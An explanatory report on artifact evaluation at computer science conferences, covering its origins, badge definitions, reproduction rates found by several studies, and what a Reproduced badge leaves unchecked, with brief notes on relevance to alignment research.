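# Artifact evaluation as a reproducibility practice for alignment research

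## What is artifact evaluation, and how does it work?

Artifact evaluation (AE) is a procedure in which a conference or journal checks the code, data and other material behind a research paper, separately from its review of the paper's text. Conferences in software engineering, programming languages, computer systems and security have used it since about 2011. An artifact evaluation committee (AEC) of volunteers, most of them doctoral students and early-career researchers, does the checking. Papers that pass carry badges on their first page.

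The procedure fills a gap in ordinary peer review, in which reviewers read a manuscript but rarely run its code, and usually could not. Solal Pirelli, who has co-chaired an evaluation at the systems conference EuroSys, explains in SIGOPS's *Artifact evaluation, present and future* that the reviewers who select a conference's papers normally have no access to the artifacts unless the authors link to an anonymised copy, so they cannot see how the authors implemented an algorithm or what raw data lie behind a figure. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) add in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* that reviewers by tradition judge whether a paper's conclusions make sense and trust that the data are real. They also note that machine learning venues, where much AI alignment research appears, run no such procedure.

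### Origins

The database conference SIGMOD introduced "experimental repeatability requirements" in 2008. The first committee to call itself an artifact evaluation committee served in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. The programme chair, Andreas Zeller, asked Carlo Ghezzi and Shriram Krishnamurthi to run it. *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* (Krishnamurthi, 2012) describes how it went. The organisers had consulted senior colleagues beforehand, and most were in favour. Some objected that packaging an artifact takes work and its value was unclear, and that a group that publishes its tool early gives it away before getting full use of it. They also worried that companies might refuse to share at all, and that some authors might skip the conference for fear of failing.

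The organisers responded with a cautious design. Evaluation began only after the conference had announced its accepted papers, so a bad result could not get a paper rejected. Authors did not have to make anything public, and they alone decided whether to report the outcome. Krishnamurthi and Ghezzi filled the committee with doctoral students and recent graduates because they thought such people knew current software tools better than senior researchers did and had more time to experiment with them. Krishnamurthi thought this was perhaps the most controversial decision, apart from having a committee at all.

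Krishnamurthi reports that the committee received artifacts for 14 of the 34 accepted papers, and that 7 of the 14 met or exceeded the expectations set by the paper. Some failures had trivial causes, such as a student sending the wrong version. Some authors had a repaired package ready within a day or two, but the committee had already disbanded and the chairs had to turn them away. The organisers also polled the paper reviewers on the 58 papers they had discussed. For 29 papers, every reviewer thought an evaluation would have answered important questions. A majority saw no use in an evaluation for only six papers, one of which had no artifact to check. Krishnamurthi warns that the organisers were in the room during the vote, which may have inflated support for evaluation.

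ECOOP, a programming-languages conference, adopted artifact evaluation for 2013. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) counted nineteen computer science conferences that had taken part by January 2016. They had also tried to measure how bad the underlying problem was.

Their interest began in 2012, when they believed they could defeat the analyses in a recent security paper and asked its authors for the prototype. Nobody answered. They tried to rebuild the system from the text, but the paper used a variable without defining it and contained a formula whose parts did not fit together. They filed a public-records request with the authors' university, which found no copy of the source code and asked for $2,263.66 to provide the authors' emails about it.

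Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015), in *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, started with 601 papers from eight conferences and five journals of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing. They excluded papers that did not rest on code or that needed unusual hardware, and some others to avoid writing to the same author twice, which left 402. Student assistants looked for the source code in the paper, on the authors' websites and in public repositories, and wrote to the authors if they couldn't find it. They counted code as unavailable if the authors sent only part of it, asked for a non-disclosure agreement or took longer than two months. One assistant then had 30 minutes to build the system, that is, to turn the source code into a working program. If that attempt failed, a second assistant had unlimited time.

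The assistants obtained and built the code for 32.3% of the papers within half an hour, and for 48.3% without the time limit. The share rises to 54.0% if it includes systems that the assistants could not build but the authors said could be built with reasonable effort. Collberg and Proebsting call this "weak repeatability". It is weak because nobody ran the experiments or compared any results with the papers.

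The results also depend on who tries to build the software. Volunteers publicly re-checked an early version of the results, and Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* lists 34 systems that they could build but the study had marked as failures. They confirmed only two failures and left 63 unexamined. Because the volunteers chose which entries to check, these counts can't be used to calculate the study's error rate, but they do suggest that the early figures were too pessimistic.

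Collberg and Proebsting asked authors whether their published code was identical to the version that produced their paper's results, apart from inconsequential bug fixes. Of the 177 who replied, 83.1% said yes, 12.4% said no but could supply the right version, and 4.5% said no and could not. So about one in six said their code versions differed, which can cause a paper-artifact mismatch, meaning a difference between what authors report in a paper and what their released code or model does. The true share may well be higher, because authors with their files in order are probably more willing to answer such a survey, and nobody compared the versions.

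### Terms and badges

An artifact is anything behind a paper that others can inspect or run, such as code, data, model weights, logs or machine-checked proofs. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, produces trained models, evaluation sets (collections of test questions or tasks) and transcripts of what models wrote or did. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model, also produces probes and sparse autoencoders. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break that activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

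Researchers usually release a trained model as a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in training. An outsider can re-evaluate the checkpoint by running the paper's tests on it again, or retrain the model from the released code and data, which takes far more effort. Neither check establishes which code and data the researchers used to make the checkpoint. Establishing that requires a provenance record, such as logs, signed run records or file hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the file changes.

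Systems conferences use three badges from ACM's longer list, and a paper can earn any combination of them. The Available badge means the artifact is in a permanent public archive, but it is almost no guarantee of quality. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that includes the verification venue TACAS, would in principle give the badge even to an artifact that partly contradicts the paper's results.

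The Functional badge means that the artifact is documented and runs. Under ACM's criteria, it must also be relevant to the paper and reasonably complete, though D'Elia and colleagues observe that many venues accept a minimal working example. For the Reproduced badge, people other than the authors must obtain the paper's main results with the help of the authors' artifacts. The results don't have to match exactly, since even two runs of the same program on the same machine can differ slightly, so evaluators have to decide how much difference to accept. Roughly a quarter of the papers that EuroSys accepted between 2021 and 2025 earned this badge.

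Reproduction now means obtaining a paper's results with the authors' artifacts, and replication means obtaining them with artifacts that someone else made independently. ACM's first badging policy used the opposite definitions. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that ACM swapped them after discussions with the US National Information Standards Organization, to match usage in other sciences. The new definitions apply to badges issued from 15 May 2020. ACM left older papers unchanged, so a "Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper means what "Reproduced" means today. Under the current definitions, an ordinary artifact evaluation cannot show that a result replicates, because the evaluators use the authors' files.

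### One artifact at EuroSys

EuroSys has offered artifact evaluation since 2021, and D'Elia and colleagues chaired it for its first five years. Their description is detailed enough to follow a single artifact through the process. Suppose the conference accepts a paper on a new storage system, whose authors report that the system answers requests twice as fast as an established one.

After a paper is accepted, its authors may choose to submit an artifact. They register the paper, choose which badges to apply for, and about two weeks later submit the package with an artifact appendix. The appendix describes the hardware, software and configuration that the artifact needs, lists the main claims it supports, and explains how to reproduce the experiment behind each claim and compare the result with the published one. For the storage system, the authors might list the twofold speed-up as a claim,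 point to the plot that shows it, give the script to run and the number of hours it takes, and note that absolute speeds will vary by machine but the ratio should stay near two.

The chairs assign the package to three or four evaluators, who begin with a short phase known as "kick the tires", in which they check whether they will be able to judge the results. Crooks, Pirelli and colleagues, who ran the 2022 evaluation and wrote a guide for its evaluators, list the questions to settle at this stage: what the paper's central claims are, how the artifact relates to each, whether the evaluator has the necessary hardware, whether the software installs, and whether one simple experiment runs to completion. The usual problems are missing instructions and remote logins that do not work. The authors fix what they can, and the chairs may reassign the artifact if an evaluator lacks the right machine.

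In the main phase, the evaluators would rerun the storage comparison and check the ratio. Crooks and colleagues also want evaluators to read enough of the code to be confident that it does what the authors describe, since a program can print the expected numbers without running the experiment. They prefer that evaluators use their own computers or a research cloud, but allow them to log in to the authors' machines for artifacts that run nowhere else.

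Throughout the evaluation, evaluators and authors exchange messages on the conference's reviewing website. The evaluators know who the authors are but remain anonymous to them. Authors receive each review as soon as the evaluator submits it, sometimes weeks before any decision, because they are expected to act on it. They can correct a script, supply a missing data file or rewrite the appendix, and then ask the evaluator to try again.

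This cooperation is the sharpest difference from paper review. Crooks and colleagues say an artifact should miss a badge only if time ran out or the authors were unresponsive or unreasonable. The authors whom the 2011 committee turned away even though they had repairs ready would probably have passed under this rule. Because authors can make repairs during evaluation, a badge describes the repaired artifact, which may differ from the one they had when they wrote the paper. Evaluation sometimes changes the paper too. According to the SIGOPS post, the EuroSys 2022 evaluation uncovered bugs that led to small changes in some papers' results, though it invalidated no claims.

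At the end, each evaluator votes yes or no on every badge the authors requested, with reasons, and the evaluators must reach a consensus. The authors then deposit the final package in an archive such as Zenodo, which assigns it a permanent identifier called a DOI. The *Call for Artifacts* for OOPSLA, a programming-languages conference, explains that a link to the code-hosting site GitHub is not enough, because authors can delete a repository or rewrite its history, and the host may close, as Google Code did.

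D'Elia and colleagues saw several cases in which authors accidentally removed key scripts or data at this late step, while tidying the package for the archive. Thorough evaluators noticed the missing files because they compared the deposit with what they had tested.

### How other venues differ

EuroSys lets authors choose whether to participate, but USENIX Security, a large security conference, has made part of the process compulsory. For 2026, it requires authors to share their artifacts when they submit the paper or justify why they cannot. If the reviewers reject the justification, the authors must provide the artifacts or have the paper rejected. After conditional acceptance, the AEC checks that everything the authors promised is permanently public and that it matches what they supplied at submission. The second check is unusual and guards against authors swapping files between review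 and publication. A paper that fails either check is rejected.

The Functional and Reproduced badges remain optional at USENIX Security, and work on them starts only after the final papers are due. This gives evaluators and authors about four weeks of discussion without the pressure of a printing deadline, but the artifact may change after the paper is final. In its *Submission instructions*, USENIX therefore recommends that authors who seek these badges cite a DOI that always leads to the latest version. Readers who want the version that existed when the paper came out have to look through the archive's version history.

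NDSS, another security conference, asks in its 2026 *Call for Artifacts* for experiments that take at most one day on an ordinary desktop computer, defined as one with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Authors whose research took longer should design scaled-down experiments and justify how these still support the paper's analyses. Those who cannot meet the hardware limit have to arrange anonymous access to a suitable machine. The definition does not mention a graphics processor, so most work on large language models would need that exception. Scaled-down experiments are also weaker evidence for claims about scale, such as the claim that a behaviour appears only in large models.

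Conferences on formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software mathematically, have gone furthest in making a paper's acceptance depend on its artifact. Many of their papers present a tool, and if the tool does not work there is little left to publish. In 2024, TACAS made evaluation compulsory for tool papers and tool demonstrations, and optional for research papers and case studies. Under the 2025 rules in CAV's *Artifact Evaluation*, tool papers also had to pass evaluation. But for 2026, CAV no longer requires artifacts for any category of paper, and the results do not affect acceptance. SPIN, a symposium in the same field, kept its strict rule for 2026. Under SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation*, a full tool paper stays in consideration only if its artifact earns at least the Functional badge.

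Programming-language conferences put more weight on what others can build from an artifact. Above the Functional badge, OOPSLA awards a Reusable badge for well-documented code that others can adapt to new inputs or use as a component in another project. Its evaluators may alter the inputs slightly to see where the artifact breaks. For OOPSLA's Reproduced badge, the committee must be able to obtain all the paper's claims, except minor ones excluded for very good reasons, whereas the EuroSys badge covers the main results. Authors must say in advance how much deviation to expect. In one model entry, the paper reports that 970 of 1,031 benchmark programs pass, and the authors warn that as few as 930 may pass on a slower virtual machine.

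These conferences also receive many proofs. POPL, which has run artifact evaluation since 2015, and OOPSLA accept mechanised proofs, which a program such as Lean or Rocq checks line by line. They do not evaluate proofs on paper, because the committee has neither the time nor the expertise to review them carefully. EuroSys and NDSS follow the same policy.

Evaluators still have to check a mechanised proof. OOPSLA asks them to look for undocumented assumptions and for the placeholder commands that let an author skip a step, "sorry" in Lean and "admit" in Rocq. It also asks them to check that the formal definitions and theorems correspond precisely to those in the paper. The software confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person has to compare that statement with the one in the paper.

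## How often do evaluated artifacts reproduce the results, and do they keep working?

### Badge outcomes

The reproduction rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against submitted artifacts or all accepted papers, as published figures from EuroSys show. The conference accepted 293 papers between 2021 and 2025. Evaluators received artifacts for 165 of them, an average of 58% of each year's papers. D'Elia and colleagues report that these artifacts earned 161 Available, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced badges. Evaluators therefore reproduced the main results for 45% of submitted artifacts, or 26% of accepted papers.

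Authors who asked for the Reproduced badge did better than either figure suggests. Their success rate was 74% in 2021, 77% in 2022, 40% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Those rates imply about 110 requests in total, of which roughly two-thirds succeeded. D'Elia and colleagues exclude 2023 as an outlier and report a success rate of 75%. They attribute that year's drop to experiments that took too long, special hardware that evaluators couldn't get and badly packaged artifacts. Excluding 2023 is generous, since a machine learning venue could expect all three problems regularly.

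Their paper also uses 28% for both the share of accepted papers that received the Reproduced badge and the share whose authors applied for it. The yearly counts in the appendix show that 28% is the average yearly share of accepted papers that received the badge. It is slightly above the pooled 26% because the larger, later years had lower shares. Similarly, 47% is given as the share of participating papers whose authors applied for the badge, but it is actually the share that received it.

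The website secartifacts collects artifact evaluation results from security conferences. The table below lists some of them alongside the EuroSys totals. The 2022 figures for USENIX Security come from *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

| Conference | Artifacts evaluated | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced, share of artifacts | Reproduced, share of requests | Source |
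|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSys 2021–2025 | 165 | 161 | 136 | 75 | 45% | about 68% | D’Elia and colleagues |
| NDSS 2024 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 26 | 68% | 87% | secartifacts |
| NDSS 2025 | 63 | 61 | 59 | 45 | 71% | 90% | secartifacts |
| NDSS 2026 | 114 | 112 | 97 | 70 | 61% | not given | secartifacts |
| USENIX Security 2022 | 114 | 107 | 98 | 65 | 57% | not given | Olszewski and colleagues |
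| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | not given | 56 | 46 | 37 | unknown | not given | secartifacts |
| USENIX Security 2026, as of June | not given | 149 | 51 | 44 | unknown | not given | secartifacts |

The list for IEEE Security and Privacy, another large security conference, includes one paper twice, so its 56 Available badges belong to 55 papers. Without the number of artifacts evaluated, nobody can calculate the conference's failure rate.

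By June, 30% of the USENIX Security 2026 artifacts with an Available badge also had the Reproduced badge, while 61% of all artifacts evaluated at NDSS 2026 earned it. The USENIX rate is probably lower partly because many authors stop once they have met the conference's sharing requirement. Of the 51 USENIX artifacts with a Functional badge, 44 (86%) also had the Reproduced badge. The list of USENIX badges may also have grown since June.

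Programming-language conferences have very high participation in artifact evaluation. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (Baldassarre, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) counts artifacts for 61 of the 77 papers at PLDI 2020 and for all 20 research papers at ECOOP 2021. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) puts participation at PLDI 2020 at about 90% of eligible papers. The two PLDI figures are consistent if about nine of the 77 papers were ineligible.

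It is harder to say how many of these artifacts reproduce. Baldassarre and colleagues observe that most artifacts get the badges their authors request. They also searched ACM's digital library in December 2020 and found 2,535 software engineering papers with an artifact badge. They report shares of 43% Available, 30% Functional, 20% Reusable, 5% Reproduced and 2% Replicated, and conclude that other researchers rarely reproduce or replicate these artifacts. The figures only weakly support that conclusion. They add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all badges, not of papers. Also, according to Winter and colleagues, committees in this field assess whether artifacts are functional and reusable but only sometimes whether results reproduce, so many papers could not have earned a Reproduced badge.

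### Selection and repair

Two features of the procedure raise success rates. The first is that authors select themselves twice. At EuroSys, 128 of the 293 accepted papers never entered the evaluation, and authors asked for the Reproduced badge on only about two-thirds of the artifacts they submitted. Authors have little reason to apply if their experiment needs a month of computing, they have lost the script behind a figure, or their employer will not release the code. Not applying is therefore not evidence that a result is wrong, but we can infer very little from the 75% success rate about papers whose authors did not apply.

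The second is repair during the evaluation, because the counts do not show how many artifacts would have passed as first submitted. The closest figure comes from the original 2011 evaluation at ESEC/FSE, where the chairs did not accept repaired packages and 7 of 14 artifacts met expectations. That sample is tiny and predates the current badges, but its pass rate is well below the 87% and 90% of requests that succeeded at NDSS in 2024 and 2025.

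### Running the artifacts without the authors

Olszewski and colleagues tried to run every artifact they could find, whether or not a committee had reviewed it, and got no help from authors beyond access to files.

The team started with 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 whose authors had trained machine learning models. The papers came from four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE Security and Privacy, NDSS and USENIX Security. The team found code for 298 papers, or 40%. For each, they followed the instructions and spent up to an hour on set-up and debugging. If the authors had supplied training code but no trained model, the team trained one for at most ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. A second person reviewed each outcome, and the team kept the most favourable result.

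Even so, 56% of the artifacts did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked an argument, a file or an output that the team needed for a comparison. About 4% gave different results from the paper, and 20% gave the same results. The artifacts that gave the same results account for about 8% of all 744 papers.

Most of the papers never got as far as a test, though these numbers are often quoted as if the papers had failed one. Where the code produced a number that the team could compare with the paper, it matched about five times in six. The other failures were mundane. One artifact had more than 70 files, no instructions, and a commented-out main program. Another was meant to support a claim of better performance but printed only "DONE!" when it finished. The five-in-six figure doesn't carry over to the artifacts that would not run, because a paper with broken code can also have a wrong result.

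Only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model. For the rest, outsiders had to retrain the model, and the ten-hour limit was hard on authors whose models took months to train. Only 22% of the artifacts specified which data to use for training and which for testing, so even a successful retraining might produce a somewhat different model.

Olszewski and colleagues also checked some of the committee's decisions. Their sample included 21 artifacts from the USENIX Security 2022 evaluation. They left out two whose data only the committee could see, followed the artifact appendices of the other 19, and agreed with the badges on 15. Most of the disagreements came from files that only the committee had permission to open, or from software packages that no longer installed properly. In one case the team would have awarded an Available badge that the committee had not. This is fairly good agreement,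 although 19 artifacts is a small sample and the team checked them soon after the evaluation.

*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026), a study at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), examined 97 artifacts that had already earned the top mark, a results-reproduced badge. They came from the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) and the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), some from 2020 and the rest from a recent year. According to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), the team worked from the published documentation and did not contact the artifacts' authors. They looked for fixes with web searches and AI tools, and generally gave each artifact an hour.

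About 12% of the artifacts were impossible to find or lacked essential parts, which left 85. Another 23 needed hardware or software outside the commonly available set-up that the team had assumed. Of the remaining 62 artifacts, 43 installed and ran within an hour, and only 23 of those 43 took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later.

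Mirkovic and colleagues report an overall success rate of 44% (43 of 97 artifacts), where success means that the artifact ran. They did not check whether the papers' claims held. They counted every artifact with unusual requirements as a failure, though some would surely have run on the right machine. Of the 62 artifacts the team could fairly try, 69% ran.

Olszewski and colleagues also report that 44% of their artifacts ran, but they left out papers for which they found no code, while the ISI team counted missing artifacts as failures. The two samples also differ in subject and age, so the matching figures are a coincidence and don't show that the Reproduced badge makes no difference.

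### Do committees improve artifacts?

Two papers from 2026 cite the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues for opposite conclusions about whether artifact evaluation helps, and neither conclusion quite matches what the study found. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites it for the claim that evaluation committees produced no statistically significant improvement in artifact availability or functionality. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) cites it as showing that evaluation improves the rate of successful reproduction.

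Olszewski and colleagues ran one formal test, which covered whether code was available but not whether it worked. They asked whether authors released code more often from 2020 onwards, when USENIX Security introduced its committee, than in earlier years. They calculated the share of papers with code in each year, then shuffled the years between the two groups 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a larger difference than the real one. This happened 6.8% of the time (p = 0.068), which they treated as no significant difference.

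The test's result of "no significant difference" gives almost no information about the effect of a committee. The comparison pooled all four conferences, but only USENIX Security had a committee during the period (CCS introduced one in 2023, after the data end). Any change at USENIX was therefore mixed with data from three conferences that had no committee. As the team describe the test, it also compared three yearly figures with seven. There are only 120 ways to divide ten years like that, so by the usual method of counting, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. The team required a value below 0.005 to call a difference significant, so the test could not have found one.

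The favourable reading is based on another observation in the same study. At USENIX Security from 2020 to 2022, artifacts that the committee had evaluated worked more often than those it had not. Olszewski and colleagues had too few cases to test this and call it anecdotal. They mention it next to the null result in their abstract, which may explain why two sets of readers drew different conclusions.

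*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, had a better design because it included conferences without a committee for comparison. It examined 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four conferences. ACSAC and WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, had introduced committees in 2017, while AsiaCCS and Euro S&P had none. The team found artifacts for 579 papers and could run 35% of them, again with an hour for debugging. Only 3.9% of all 2,009 papers had an artifact that reproduced results, this time to within 10%.

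Two of the conferences had committees. At ACSAC, over 90% of artifacts went through the committee, and those that did were significantly more likely to run, though only 40% of ACSAC's artifacts ran overall. WiSec's artifacts performed much like those from the conferences without committees. Olszewski and colleagues conclude that a committee alone does not necessarily lead to more reproducible artifacts. That seems right, but WiSec may be a hard case, since wireless research often needs special equipment. WiSec's artifacts were better documented than those at the comparison conferences, with 45% having complete instructions, against 31% at Euro S&P and 18% at AsiaCCS.

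Winter and colleagues gathered 3,650 articles from 64 editions of software engineering and programming languages conferences held between 2011 and 2020. They compared articles whose artifacts had passed evaluation with all the others, looking for outward signs of quality such as documentation and continued maintenance. They did not run any code.

In random samples of 100 evaluated artifacts and 100 others, about the same number had a README, the file that normally explains how to use the software (84 evaluated, 86 other). The READMEs of evaluated artifacts were about twice as long, averaging 1,389 words against 645. A few of the other artifacts had much more extensive manuals and examples, which suggests that these were written for people who wanted to use the tool rather than check a paper. About half of each sample had no licence file, so people may not know whether they are allowed to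 reuse the code.

In a comparison of 1,920 GitHub repositories, evaluated artifacts were updated for longer after publication, and more often, than unevaluated ones. These differences were statistically significant but small. On each measure of activity, the share of repositories reaching any given level differed by at most about 11 percentage points between the two groups.

Evaluation did not bring authors more citations. Winter and colleagues found a significant difference in citations in only two of the 64 conference editions, and in both it concerned short papers with artifacts that had no badge.

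### Links, software and reuse

The clearest benefit in the ten-year data is in artifact availability. Winter and colleagues collected the links to each article's artifacts and checked whether at least one still worked.

| Article group | Articles | With an artifact link | With a working link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated, Available badge | 683 | 676 | 675 (99.9%) |
| Evaluated, no Available badge | 602 | 473 | 431 (91.1%) |
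| Not evaluated, Available badge | 71 | 67 | 65 (97.0%) |
| Not evaluated, no Available badge | 2,294 | 1,148 | 1,032 (89.9%) |

Among articles that had a link but no Available badge, the artifact was still available for 91.1% of evaluated articles and 89.9% of the others. The larger difference is between articles with and without the badge, which requires authors to use a permanent archive. Winter and colleagues found that 23% of links to university and other institutional websites were dead, compared with 4% of links to public code-hosting sites such as GitHub and about 1% of DOIs. Some of the gap between articles with and without the badge reflects age, because ACM introduced the badge only in 2017 and older links have had longer to break.

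More recent checks also show that links now last fairly well. In March 2025, D'Elia and colleagues looked up the EuroSys artifacts with Available badges and found that all but two were still accessible. One had been in a GitHub repository that disappeared. The other had been on Zenodo, which removed it at the uploader's request and left only a notice, so even a DOI does not guarantee access. Rani tried to download 1,916 artifacts from the four leading security conferences of 2023 to 2025 and failed with only 24. Downloading is a stronger test than checking links, because a working web page may no longer hold the files.

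An artifact that is still available can stop working, because most research code depends on dozens of other people's packages, which change or disappear. Olszewski and colleagues report this as the most common problem they met. Authors often failed to say which version of a package they had used, and the current version did not work. Some repositories from as late as 2022 relied on the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, which the standard installer no longer offered, so the team had to build it from source code. D'Elia and colleagues also point to dependencies that authors neither list nor archive. They cite Guilloteau and colleagues' 2024 review of artifacts from leading conferences on parallel and distributed systems, which found widespread concerns about longevity.

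Olszewski and colleagues recommend packaging the whole environment in a container, which bundles the program with the software it needs. This delays the decay but does not fully solve the problem, since some of the artifacts in the ISI study came in containers or virtual machine images, and 38% of them combined more than one packaging method. Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", in which the published version stays frozen as a record while other researchers update linked versions to work with new software. Ballon reports this as a proposal, with no results yet on whether anyone would do the maintenance.

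It is unclear whether people reuse evaluated artifacts more often than others. Winter and colleagues searched the articles in their collection for links to artifacts by other authors. They found links to 48 evaluated artifacts and 40 others, or about 4% and 3% of the articles with artifact links in each group. But only 61 articles linked to the evaluated artifacts, while 138 linked to the others. A few popular tools without badges could account for the higher number.

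Counting links also misses much of what researchers take from each other. Baldassarre and colleagues had teams read 170 software engineering papers from 2020 and record six kinds of reuse, including methods, data sets and earlier results used as a baseline. They found more than 1,600 instances. Most of the sources were publications or websites, and only 57 were GitHub repositories. Reuse is therefore common in the field, but there is little sign that badges cause it, and Baldassarre and colleagues consider it unclear whether evaluation leads to reused artifacts.

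### What the comparisons can show about cause

All of these studies are observational, and researchers who send their code to a committee are likely to be the ones who kept it in order anyway. If evaluated artifacts run more often, as they did at ACSAC, the authors' care could explain the whole difference. Comparing conferences avoids part of this problem, but a conference that introduces a committee may already have members who care about reproducibility, and its papers may need less unusual hardware.

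A general rise in artifact sharing complicates comparisons over time. Rani started from records of 2,268 papers at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025, and about 84% had a usable artifact link. In the earlier sample of machine learning papers from the same conferences, 40% had code. The samples are not strictly comparable, but a change of that size is probably real. Committees, USENIX Security's artifact-sharing requirement, the habits of younger researchers and the convenience of GitHub may all have contributed, and these figures cannot separate their effects.

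The argument for a causal effect is strongest for the Available badge, because the mechanism is known: files in permanent archives disappear less often than files on a university web page. Winter and colleagues treat this as a plausible causal effect and the rest of their findings as associations. A conference could get the same benefit by requiring a DOI, without a committee to test artifacts.

There is also direct evidence that evaluation changes individual artifacts. For example, the EuroSys evaluators who noticed that scripts were missing from the final archive got the authors to restore them. None of these studies measured how often this happens or how much difference it makes to later users. A conference could find out with fairly little effort by keeping a copy of each artifact as first submitted, then asking outsiders to run both that copy and the final one a year later. Both copies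 would have the same authors and paper, so any difference would come from the changes made between them.

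## What does a Reproduced badge leave unchecked?

A Reproduced badge covers a paper's main results, but authors usually draw conclusions that go beyond them. Suppose they report that a training method makes a language model less likely to deceive users, based on a lower score on a set of test questions. An evaluator who downloads the checkpoint, runs the scoring script and gets the same score has shown that these files can produce that score. The conclusion also depends on whether the questions measure deception, whether the authors trained the model on any of them, and whether the method works on other models.

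A successful rerun still helps rule out some errors. If a paper contains a figure that was mistyped or came from an unreleased version of the code, the evaluator will probably get a different answer.

### Who chooses the claims

Evaluators work from the claims that authors chose for the artifact appendix, and D'Elia and colleagues report that committees usually award badges after evaluating only some of a paper's experiments. ACM's definition refers to the "main results" but doesn't specify which results those are or whether evaluators must obtain all of them. Several times, EuroSys evaluators asked authors why they had left out a part of the paper that the evaluators considered important. The chairs could do little except mediate, because they didn't know the papers well enough to judge who was right.

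The paper's reviewers have a clear idea of what evidence they expect from the artifact, but nobody writes it down or passes it to the AEC. In the deception example, the reviewers might have accepted the paper because of an experiment on a second model, while the authors listed only the experiment on the first, and the paper would carry the same badge as if they had listed both.

D'Elia and colleagues suggest adding a field to the review form for the claims and core experiments that the artifact should support. In the longer term, they would have authors state in the paper which results others can reproduce. Reviewers could accept that list or ask for more, and the AEC would check the artifact against the agreed list. If the artifact fell short, the reviewers would decide whether the conference should still accept the paper.

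Krishnamurthi had a similar idea after running the first committee. If a conference evaluated artifacts during paper review, a reviewer could ask the AEC a question whose answer might change their decision. Both proposals would remove a safeguard of the 2011 design, under which a bad evaluation could not cause a paper to be rejected.

### Authors' machines and loose definitions

Some evaluators must run experiments on the authors' own computers, which D'Elia and colleagues think casts doubt on the objectivity and validity of the evaluation. An evaluator who logs in remotely can't easily tell whether a command runs the released code. The experiment may also depend on files missing from the public archive. D'Elia and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more papers need powerful graphics processors, since many research groups can't afford to rent them just for an evaluation.

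At NDSS, authors can apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges without the Available badge. The evaluators then see the files, but the authors need not release them to anyone else. *The goals of artifact evaluation*, a blog post by someone who has evaluated artifacts for NDSS and two cryptography conferences, points out that the only outcome then is a stamp on the paper. Readers have to trust that the evaluators did their job.

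ACM's definition of the Reproduced badge requires other people to obtain the results "in a subsequent study". According to Winter and colleagues, software engineering researchers disagree about whether a committee's review counts as such a study or whether the badge requires separate research. EuroSys and NDSS count the committee's review. D'Elia and colleagues describe a "hidden curriculum" of unwritten criteria, which people learn only by going through several evaluations. Two papers with the same badge may therefore have been checked to quite different degrees. Where a conference publishes the artifact appendix, readers can learn more from the claims listed there than from the badge.

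### Errors that reproduce perfectly

If a paper's code contains a mistake, anyone who runs the code repeats it. A common mistake in machine learning is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and makes it look better than it is. Keita and Homan cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage errors in 294 published papers across 17 scientific fields. An evaluator who ran the code from one of these papers would get the same inflated score and confirm the result.

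Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) describe several related practices in *Position*. Some authors stop training when the test score looks best, or train several times and keep the best checkpoint. Others leave out difficult test examples, or combine the predictions of several models without mentioning it. A careful reader of the code might notice the last two, but choices made during training may leave no trace in the release, especially if authors publish only the trained model.

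A result can also depend on a detail that nobody thought mattered. Eide's slides for an NDSS talk, *Reflections on Artifact Evaluation*, quote an earlier paper's finding that a seemingly harmless change to an experimental set-up can lead systems researchers to the wrong conclusion. Evaluators who use the original set-up will not discover such a dependence. Containers make discovery even less likely because they preserve the details that someone would need to vary.

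Sometimes only a separate study shows that a result is fragile. D'Elia and colleagues mention one by Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller, who re-examined a published method for working out the input format a program accepts. The original results held in part but were too optimistic for more realistic inputs.

Evaluators could find bugs by reading the code, but the blogger thinks they are very unlikely to in the time they have, and even less likely to catch an author who fakes results. The post also describes artifacts that passed every check in the appendix even though their code was largely undocumented and full of bad practices. Evaluators catch some errors, as they did at EuroSys in 2022, but nobody has counted the ones they miss.

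### Should evaluators try to verify results?

Many researchers who take part in artifact evaluation doubt that its main purpose should be verification. *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, 2023) summarises a discussion at HotOS, a workshop for computer systems researchers. The participants agreed that evaluation should mainly ensure that artifacts are available and reusable. They thought that verifying claims took everyone too much time, given the few weeks available, and most thought current reproductions were well below the necessary standard. Most also wondered whether conferences should drop the Reproduced badge.

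First- and second-year doctoral students can judge whether an artifact is available and works, but some participants worried that they may lack the expertise to test a result thoroughly, and that evaluators face no consequences for doing the job badly. Others feared that students would avoid work that can't easily earn all three badges, such as building new hardware.

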